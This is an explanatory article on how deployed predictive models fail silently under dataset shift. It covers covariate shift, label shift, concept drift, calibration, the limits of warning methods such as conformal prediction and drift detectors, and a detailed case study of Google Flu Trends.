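# Deployed Predictive Models That Kept Running After the World Changed

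## What a predictive model assumes about the world, and how the world can change

A predictive model is a formula that turns measurements into an estimate of something not yet known. A computer derives the formula from past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, retailers to forecast sales, and email providers to identify spam. The true outcome, once known, is called the label. A model is deployed when an organisation uses its output to make or inform real decisions about new cases.

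A deployed model can lose accuracy while it continues to accept inputs and return numbers in the usual format, with no error message, alarm or shutdown. This is a silent failure, and its usual cause is dataset shift, a difference between the data developers used to build the model and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives two well-known examples. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, missed the swine flu epidemic, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert from the software company Epic Systems in April 2020. Other documented silent failures include further hospital models, demand forecasts during the COVID-19 lockdowns, credit models used while relief programs hid missed payments, and fraud and spam filters whose opponents keep changing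 their methods.

### Fitting, testing and freezing a model

Suppose a lender holds records of 50,000 finished loans. For each loan the records contain some inputs x (income, existing debts, payment history) and a label y (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Developers choose a family of formulas, and an algorithm searches it for the one, f, whose outputs f(x) lie closest to the labels. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, write the quantity that the search makes as small as possible as

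R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of past cases and L is a loss, a measure of the distance between output and label such as the squared difference (y − f(x))². The lender really wants a small error on borrowers it has not yet met. Nobody can compute that, so the average over past cases stands in for it.

A flexible formula can fit the chance details of past cases so closely that it predicts other cases poorly, which is called overfitting. To check for this, developers set aside some loans at random, say 10,000, fit the formula on the other 40,000, and measure its error on the 10,000. If they find the error acceptable, the lender's software applies the formula unchanged to each new application.

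This test is a good guard against overfitting, but it gives no information about later data. Both parts of a random split come from the same branches, years and economy, so, as Dockès and colleagues point out, there can be no dataset shift between them. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a misnomer to describe the two parts as independent. The held-out error estimates the error on more cases of the same kind. Using it as a forecast for next year assumes that next year's cases will follow the same distribution, which the test does not check.

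*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures on X-ray images. It scored 0.78 on a randomly chosen test set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the score fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the circumstances in which staff took the images. The random test set could not reveal this because it shared those circumstances with the training data, and a hospital with other scanners would have had no reason to expect a score of 0.78.

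External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or period its developers did not use, is more demanding. But it still relies on existing data, and Dockès and colleagues add that separately collected datasets can share a bias. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every study.

### Three kinds of shift

The assumption behind the held-out test concerns the joint distribution P(x,y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. It factors in two equivalent ways:

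P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)

P(x) is the mix of inputs, and P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome for given inputs, which a risk model estimates. P(y) is the overall frequency of each outcome. In medicine, the frequency of the outcome of interest is called its prevalence. P(x|y) is the mix of inputs among cases with a given outcome. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x,y) between the data used to fit a model and the data it is applied to, and classifies shifts by which factor changes.

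In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a car insurer whose model uses the driver's age might advertise to pensioners, making its customers older on average. Drivers of any given age are as likely to make a claim as before, so the model's estimates should in principle remain right, but the developers may have had few 70-year-olds to learn from. Dockès and colleagues tested this problem by training models to predict who smokes among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on the older group. Performance fell less for a flexible model than for a linear one, which may fit well only in the region where most of its training cases lay.

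In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Flu is far more common in January than in July, but it causes much the same coughs and aches in both months. A coughing patient is therefore more likely to have flu in January. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), which implies that P(y|x) changes with P(y) unless the inputs separate the outcomes perfectly. A model trained on July data will therefore underestimate the chance of flu in January.

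Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so the same inputs now go with a different outcome. Suppose someone looking for a flat trains a mail filter to put rental listings at the top of her inbox. After she signs a lease, the same listings keep arriving at the same rate, but she no longer wants them. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, consider concept drift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation. Correcting for it requires new labelled cases. The table follows their account of what changes in each kind of shift.

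| Kind of shift | Mix of inputs | Frequency of outcome | Look of cases with a given outcome | Chance of outcome for given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | stays |
| Label shift | changes | changes | stays | changes |
| Concept drift | may stay | may change | changes | changes |

The names are less settled than the table suggests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers use several terms for the same idea and sometimes use the same term for different ideas. They prefer "concept shift" to "concept drift". *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that research on data streams often uses "concept drift" for every kind of change. The narrower sense is more useful to anyone running a model, because different kinds of change need different remedies.

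Real changes also combine these kinds of shift. In a single quarter, a recession can alter who applies for loans, how many borrowers default and how likely a borrower with a given income is to default. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change, calling them rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and studies a broader class that contains both. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the cause. A new advertising campaign points to covariate shift, for example, while the start of the flu season points to label shift.

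### Measuring performance, and what prevalence does to it

Many deployed models return a score, and the organisation sets a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that do not trigger an alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what the person answering the alerts sees day to day.

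The score can also be judged without a threshold, by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC (also called the c-statistic), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but the model would then understate risk by half.

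All these measures need labels, which are not available right away. The label delay, the time between a prediction and when its true outcome becomes known, may be days for an infection and many months for a loan.

An invented example shows how much a model's performance can change even when the model doesn't. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 cases, first when 10% of them have the outcome and later when 2% do.

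| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the outcome | 1,000 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of these) | 800 | 160 |
| Cases without the outcome | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 900 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,700 | 1,140 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

Almost half of the alerts that staff receive used to be genuine, and now only one in seven is, although the formula, threshold, sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The share of all cases that the model classifies correctly even rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.8%, because the easy negatives have become more numerous, and a manager would find that figure reassuring. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how common the outcome is, since it drops by only a third when the outcome becomes five times rarer. González and colleagues measured this effect on Amazon product reviews, using the share of reviews that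 a classifier marked positive as an estimate of the true share. The average error was 3.5 percentage points when training and test data had the same prevalence, and about 17 points when their prevalence differed by 50 points.

An alert from this model is eight times as likely in a case with the outcome as in one without it (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of the outcome by eight. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. At 2% prevalence, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%. Someone who knows the new prevalence can correct a model's probabilities in the same way without refitting it, as Dockès and colleagues note.

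All this holds for label shift, where P(x|y) stays fixed. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment of the positive and negative predictive values* (2008) points out that sensitivity and specificity are permanent properties of a test, as textbooks often treat them, only if disease status alone affects the result. If the patients who still come in are mostly mild cases, and mild cases score lower, sensitivity falls as well.

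### A later time and another place

Developers fit a model on data from certain places and years, but users may apply it later or elsewhere. Either change can break the assumption that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x,y), is the same in training and in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to recognise types of terrain in satellite images from one season. It can misclassify images from another season or from a region with different terrain.

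Van Calster and colleagues give medical examples of each. A difference between places appeared in a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models tested also ranked patients somewhat better at the specialist centres, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

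EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of change over time. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula was fixed, so the average estimate could rise only because the patients had changed, and they had become older. Yet a smaller share of them died, so the same recorded risk factors now implied a lower risk of death. The researchers pointed to improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. Covariate shift and concept drift therefore occurred together over the decade, but neither was visible in the AUC, which moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

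*Validation of prediction models* (Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2017) used a single model to examine both differences between hospitals and changes over time. The model predicted death within a year for 14,857 heart-failure patients at 90 Ontario hospitals in 1999–2001 and 2004–2005. For a patient with the same recorded characteristics, the risk ranged from about 17% to 29% across 95% of the hospitals. Between the two periods, the odds of death fell by 11%. The effects of individual predictors, such as age and blood pressure, hardly varied between hospitals or periods. This is a mild pattern, because it is mainly the baseline risk that varies, and adjusting the baseline would correct most of the error. But the two periods were only a few years apart, with no upheaval between them, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a pandemic or a financial crisis.

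A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere can check for a change of place before the first alert goes out. It can test the model on its own past patients, or run it for some weeks with the output hidden from clinicians, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest. A change over time happens after launch, so finding it takes repeated measurement, either against labels as they arrive or with a drift monitor, a separate procedure that compares a model's current inputs, outputs or errors with those of a reference period.

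## Why the model raises no alarm and stays confident

The software that runs a model makes no such measurement unless someone adds it. At the lender from the previous section, for example, the prediction service receives a loan application from another program as a list of named fields. It checks the form of each field, for instance that the income is a number, and fills any empty field with a default, often zero or the average from the training data. It then puts the values into the formula to get a score, compares the score with a threshold, and returns "approve" or "refer to staff".

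Each of these steps runs without error on any well-formed input. If the other program starts to send monthly income instead of yearly income, each value is still a number and each applicant still gets a decision. An error message appears only when the computer cannot carry out a step, such as when a field contains text it cannot convert. Engineers usually monitor such a service with uptime checks, which are automatic test requests sent every minute or so. These checks test whether an answer comes back in time and in the expected format, but they cannot test whether it is right, because nobody will know for months whether the borrower defaults.

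### The surest answer where there were no data

Suppose the model has a single input x, the borrower's debts as a multiple of yearly income, and computes the probability of default as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with z = −3 + 2x.

This is logistic regression, one of the most common forms of risk model. All the past borrowers had values of x between 0 and 2. The formula gives 27% at x = 1 and 73% at x = 2. An applicant with x = 5 gets 99.9%, the most confident prediction of the three, although the lender has never seen such a borrower.

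The formula multiplies the odds of default by about 7.4 for each extra unit of x, at every value of x, but the past loans support that multiplication only up to x = 2. A curve that followed the same path to x = 2 and then leveled off at 75% would fit the past loans just as well, and it would give 75% at x = 5. The 99.9% therefore comes from the developers' choice of formula, and it may be right or badly wrong. The scale also has no value that means "no similar cases". Even an output of 50% describes a familiar kind of case, because it means that about half of similar borrowers defaulted.

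Decision trees extrapolate differently. A tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and returns the share of past loans in the same group that defaulted. If its last question is whether x exceeds 1.5, the outermost group holds the loans between 1.5 and 2, of which about 62% defaulted if the formula above describes them correctly. The tree then returns 62% at x = 1.8, 5 and 500. Models that add up or average many trees also level off. Their output is less extreme than the logistic model's, but it gives no more warning, since an applicant who resembles hundreds of past borrowers gets the same figure as one who resembles none.

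Default filling hides a problem in the opposite way, by making an incomplete case look ordinary. If x is missing for a borrower whose debts are twice her income, her estimated risk falls from 73% to 27% when the service fills in an average of 1, and to 5% when it fills in zero. The formula may still work well for borrowers who really have no debts. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, list this among the unsafe failure modes of medical software. A system may predict a low risk of disease when relevant data are missing, and a clinician who sees only the prediction may not realise how little data it is based on. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this situation from covariate shift because the input now contains less information about the answer.

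### Experiments on confidence under shift

Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units, can behave like the logistic formula. In a ReLU network, a common design, each unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the network's confidence.

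Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% far from the data. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the scores change at different rates. The gap between the highest score and the rest then grows without limit, and softmax converts that gap into a probability near 100%. This holds for almost any starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

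The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested images separately. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as ships and cats. Its average confidence was 95% on test photographs of these objects and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten kinds. After they trained the network to return low confidence on random noise, its average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday objects.

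High confidence on inputs extremely far from the training data comes from a model's design, which developers can change. Hein and colleagues showed that networks whose scores fade with distance from the training cases approach equal probabilities for all classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class dominates far from the data. But most shifts that hospitals and lenders meet are much smaller, such as older patients or a new scanner, and these theorems do not establish how a model will behave under them.

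Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured these moderate shifts for seven methods of producing confidence. Their measures included the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups B by stated confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

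where |B| is the number of predictions in a group and n is the total. A model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20.

The team applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 images at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. For an ordinary network, the expected calibration error exceeded 0.28 on the worst quarter of the distorted test sets. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced that figure to 0.18. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, reduced it to 0.11.

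The online advertising experiment used data closer to a lender's or retailer's. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to predict clicks, then scrambled some of the category codes to roughly imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median was 0.100, no improvement on the ordinary network, though it ranked clicks better at most levels of scrambling.

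Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three recent image model designs start out underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated confidence implies. On a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet test set, accuracy fell for all models, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, which partly cancelled the recent models' initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this offset. With one recent model, temperature scaling left the ECE 0.034 higher under the strongest distortions than no correction did.

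The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the images. Calibration error again rose with classification error in every design they tested. They attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar images, which few hospitals have for their own task.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including changes of scanner, hospital population and tissue stain (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. But improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the original kind of data, so a developer who tests only on that data may reject the more robust model.

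*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling barely changed one model's expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 0.400 to 0.403, because developers set the scaling constant once, on clear images. A final layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with a lower ECE than most rivals at every level of distortion. The Gaussian-process layer and the training method reduce the error, but neither alerts operators that a shift has occurred.

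### What the available warnings guarantee

Developers can supplement a model's probability with any of several methods that signal when a prediction is doubtful. Each method works under particular conditions, and the loan example helps show where those conditions fail.

An ensemble can provide a warning when its members disagree, but they may not disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Neural networks that start from different random values often agree where they had training data and diverge where they had none. Models that share a formula may keep agreeing. Suppose ten logistic models, fitted to different samples of the same loans, all have a constant of −3 and slopes between 1.8 and 2.2. At x = 5, they all give a probability of default above 99.7%. Under concept drift, if all the members learned the old relation between inputs and outcome, they will agree on an outdated answer.

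Abstention means withholding a prediction when confidence is low and passing the case to a person. Challen and colleagues recommend it as the fail-safe design for clinical software, both for low confidence and for inputs unlike the training data. A developer can set the cut-off so that the error rate among answered cases is acceptable on test data, but that rate holds after the shift only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. If the lender withholds every probability between 40% and 60%, its service abstains for x between about 1.3 and 1.7, where it has plenty of past loans, but answers at x = 5. Hein and colleagues likewise point out that, for ReLU networks, a reject option based on confidence cannot catch inputs on which confidence is close to 100%.

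Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Developers take labelled cases that they did not use to fit the model, note the probability the model gave to the true outcome in each, and find the threshold that 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the service returns every outcome whose probability reaches that threshold. With a small adjustment for the number of labelled cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. The guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Dataset shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

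If past values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the formula is right in that range, the level in the loan example is about 32%. At x = 1.5 the set contains both default and repayment, which correctly shows that either could happen. At x = 5 it contains only default, the narrowest possible answer, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. A method can still be useful without its guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that shift voids the distribution-free guarantee of its own method for language models. When the language of the questions changed, the method still had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. However, an operator would need labels from the new language to measure those errors.

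Out-of-distribution detection instead checks whether the inputs themselves look unfamiliar. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect such inputs in tabular medical records. The most informative recent test, *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), studied large pretrained models for tabular data. It compared 15 existing warning signals and a new one, CALD, on 14 datasets with known shifts, half of which did little or no harm to accuracy.

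CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay right on a set of familiar, labelled cases while contradicting its own earlier predictions on a batch of new ones. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these two tasks interfere with each other, and the error on the familiar cases stays high. If that error ends up unusually low, the batch is probably unfamiliar, and CALD raises an alarm. The table compares CALD with the simplest signal, the model's own confidence across a batch of 128 cases. Both methods used thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 5% of familiar batches.

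| Dataset | Change in accuracy after the shift (points) | Alarms from stated confidence | Alarms from CALD (TabICL model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | −8.9 | 97% | 100% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 74% | 71% |
| Covertype (forest types) | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Stated confidence is more useful than the earlier experiments might suggest, because individual probabilities can be far too high and yet, across a whole batch, differ detectably from their usual pattern. But the resulting alarms are hard to interpret. On Adult Income, confidence triggered an alarm on every batch although the model had become more accurate. CALD avoided that mistake but missed more than a quarter of the heart-disease batches, where accuracy fell by almost 16 points. With TabPFN, the other pretrained model in the study,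 CALD caught only 19% of the harmful Camelyon17 batches. Operators still need labels to learn whether an alarm reflects a real problem, and they can't conclude from the lack of an alarm that the model is working well.

CALD's formal guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not ensure that CALD will catch a harmful shift of ordinary size. If its designers compare a new batch with K familiar ones and aim for a false-alarm rate of α, the true rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α at 5% and K at 50, that is about 7%. This bound holds only if the familiar batches are exchangeable and the settings are fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues note that it does not cover their main results, because they chose one setting using data with known shifts. They also place pure label shift, concept drift and engineering errors outside the method's scope.

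If concept drift occurs while the mix of inputs stays the same, a fixed model returns the same mix of scores, confidences and prediction sets as before. No calculation on the model's inputs and outputs alone can then reveal the change. This limitation applies to every method in this section.

### Alarms and disconnections in aircraft

Designers can build a warning into an automated machine that measures the same quantity more than once. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, explains in its *Final Report* (2012) that the autopilot disconnected because the measured speeds became inconsistent. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed. It rejected the air data, and it also disengaged the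 automatic throttle and changed to a mode with fewer protections. A cockpit warning alerted the pilots that the autopilot had disconnected, and they took over.

The system could do this without the true airspeed, because disagreement between the probes showed that at least one reading was wrong. A typical prediction service has one value for each input and one formula, so it has nothing to compare. An ensemble has several formulas, but they all use the same input value, which may be faulty. A closer equivalent would be a lender that gets income figures from both the applicant and payroll records and stops the automatic decision when the two differ.

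The disconnection did not prevent the accident. The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and that their control inputs destabilised the aircraft. Its director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said in remarks reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the accident resulted above all from the crew's loss of situation awareness. Some of the automation also kept operating after its data became unreliable. According to The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, the flight director, which displays steering instructions, continued to give the pilot wrong ones. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds.

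An autopilot can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985, one of the four engines of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power over the Pacific, and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the controls further and further to the left, using up the correction available. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived thousands of metres before the crew regained control. The US National Transportation Safety Board named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. The position of the control wheel showed the growing correction, but the crew did not act on it. Default filling can mask a fault in much the same way. Decisions continue at the usual rate while the share of filled fields climbs, and only someone who looks at that share will notice.

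## Google Flu Trends: when the service that produced the data changed

From November 2008 to August 2015, Google Flu Trends used counts of web searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. One to two weeks after each estimate, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the figure Google was trying to match, which was the share of doctor visits by patients with a flu-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). Google could therefore check each estimate within two weeks. Yet from the summer of 2011 the estimates were too high almost every week for two years, and Google did not change the model until August 2013.

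### 45 search terms out of 50 million

To build the model described in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) counted weekly searches for the 50 million most common queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week to get a query fraction. They counted each exact wording separately, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" were different queries.

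The model has a single input, Q(t), the summed fractions of the chosen queries in week t. It estimates I(t), the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

logit(I(t)) = α · logit(Q(t)) + ε, with logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here α is a coefficient fitted to past data and ε is the error. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%.

To choose the queries, the team fitted this formula to each of the 50 million separately, in each of nine US regions. Each fit used 96 weeks of CDC data, and the team correlated its estimates with the CDC figures for 32 other weeks. Four such splits in nine regions gave 36 correlations per query, and the team ranked the queries by their average correlation. They then added up queries from the top of the list and found that the first 45 together fit the held-out data best. Finally, they fitted α to all 128 weeks in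 the nine regions, a total of 1,152 data points. On 42 later weeks they had not used, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion.

The 1,152 points come from only four flu seasons, so they hold less information than the same number of independent points would. Among 50 million queries, many will closely follow four winters despite being unrelated to flu. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best queries, and accuracy dropped steeply when the team added the 81st, "oscar nominations". In 2014, David Lazer and three co-authors argued in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the first version of the model detected winter as well as flu. They said the developers threw out odd search terms ad hoc. Ginsberg and colleagues, however, reported that they chose the cut-off of 45 queries by fit, and that all the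 unrelated queries ranked below it.

Searches about illness can follow winter more than flu. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, an evaluation by Google and CDC staff, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) broke down the search volume behind the original model. Searches for complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of it, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, antibiotics 12%, and symptoms of flu itself only 8%. In an ordinary winter all these searches rise together, so testing the model on held-out weeks could not show which of them depended on flu. The CDC also supplied no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so the model's developers had no summer data to fit.

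### A pandemic in spring

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with medical records for the whole country, the Mid-Atlantic states and New York City. It measured the size of each epidemic by how much flu-like illness exceeded the level expected for the time of year. For the spring wave, the excess in Google's estimates was only 2 to 3% of that in the medical records. In New York City, the wave was larger than any other flu epidemic of that decade, but Google's estimates for New York State stayed near the usual level for the season.

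Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC figures during the pandemic, while searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well short of them. They suggest that people may use different search terms when they fall ill in summer, and that people with mild illness were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks, which would have raised the CDC figures. Either way, this was concept drift, because the same volume of bronchitis and pneumonia searches now corresponded to more flu-like illness than before.

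Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The new model used the same basic method but added CDC data from the first months of the pandemic and allowed less common queries. The table gives Cook and colleagues' comparison of the two models.

| | Original model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | about 40 | about 160 |
| Share of queries containing the word "flu" | 14% | 72% |
| Search volume from flu symptoms | 8% | 69% |
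| Search volume from complications and their symptoms | 48% | 17% |
| Correlation with CDC figures, March–August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with CDC figures, August–December 2009 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The rise in correlation from 0.29 to 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new model's training data included that spring and summer. Estimates can also be highly correlated with the true figures and still be far off. If every estimate were double the true figure, the correlation would still be 1. In the autumn of 2009, the original model's estimates were far below the CDC's, even though the correlation was 0.92. Olson and colleagues criticise Google's reliance on correlation for this reason and recommend also comparing the start, peak and total size of each epidemic.

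### Too high in 100 of 108 weeks

In the week of 13 January 2013, the 2009 model estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Nature reported the discrepancy in February, and Olson and colleagues later calculated that the model's estimate of the whole epidemic's size was 2.7 times that in the CDC data. The model also put the start of the season eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

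*The Parable of Google Flu* showed that the estimates were already too high in 2011. They exceeded the CDC figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, and overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. Google's engineers had measured error in percentage points, which made that season's errors look small. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account of the failure, gives 1.13 points as the largest error before the 2012–13 season. That error occurred in the first week of 2012, when Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%, which made the estimate 64% too high.

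Lazer and his co-authors also compared the model with a forecast that used no search data at all, only CDC figures at least two weeks old and the time of year. The average absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Google's estimates and 0.311 for this simple forecast. A third method, which combined the two, had an average error of 0.232. In the form the team later published, the combined method is

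F(t) = α + β₁G(t) + β₂F(t−2) + β₃[G(t−2) − F(t−2)] + β₄[G(t−3) − F(t−3)] + s(t),

where F is the CDC figure, G is Google's estimate and s is an adjustment for the week of the year. The terms in square brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks earlier.

These terms help because the errors were autocorrelated, meaning that the error in one week predicted the error in the next. If an estimate has been about two points too high for several weeks, it is probably about two points too high now and can be corrected by subtracting two. Errors that varied randomly around zero could not be corrected this way. The autocorrelation therefore implies that much of the error was systematic and could have been reduced using CDC figures that were already published. The two-week delay in those figures mattered little because the error lasted for months.

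Google's drift monitor examined only the searches. Copeland and colleagues describe "spike detectors" that compared the latest count of each query with its past variation and removed sudden jumps. The engineers designed the detectors for surges of three to seven days, the usual length of surges caused by news. In the winter of 2012–13, searches stayed high for the whole season, and the detectors did not correct for the increase.

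The engineers evaluated the model after every season, but Copeland and colleagues say that they did not refit it each year because the 2009 version was performing well. Google's accounts conflict, since Stefansen (2014) wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that the company retrained the original model once a year. The revision dates listed by independent researchers (2009, August 2013 and August 2014) support Copeland and colleagues.

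### News coverage or Google's own changes

Copeland and colleagues at Google attributed the error to heavy press coverage of the 2012–13 season, which they concluded had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. In *When Google got flu wrong*, Butler (2013) reported that several outside researchers suspected the same thing. Butler also mentioned that New York State had declared a public health emergency that January. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned before the service's first pandemic that panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates.

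News coverage can change how often people make these searches. When the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in 2008, Google saw searches for it rise immediately. Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks around the start of May 2009 from their calculations because of the media attention. But coverage in the winter of 2012–13 cannot explain why the estimates had been too high since August 2011.

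*The Parable of Google Flu* adds that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is weaker because the model's training data included the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu scare. The selection procedure would have tended to reject queries that jumped at those times without a matching rise in illness, so good estimates for those months do not show that the model could withstand a new scare.

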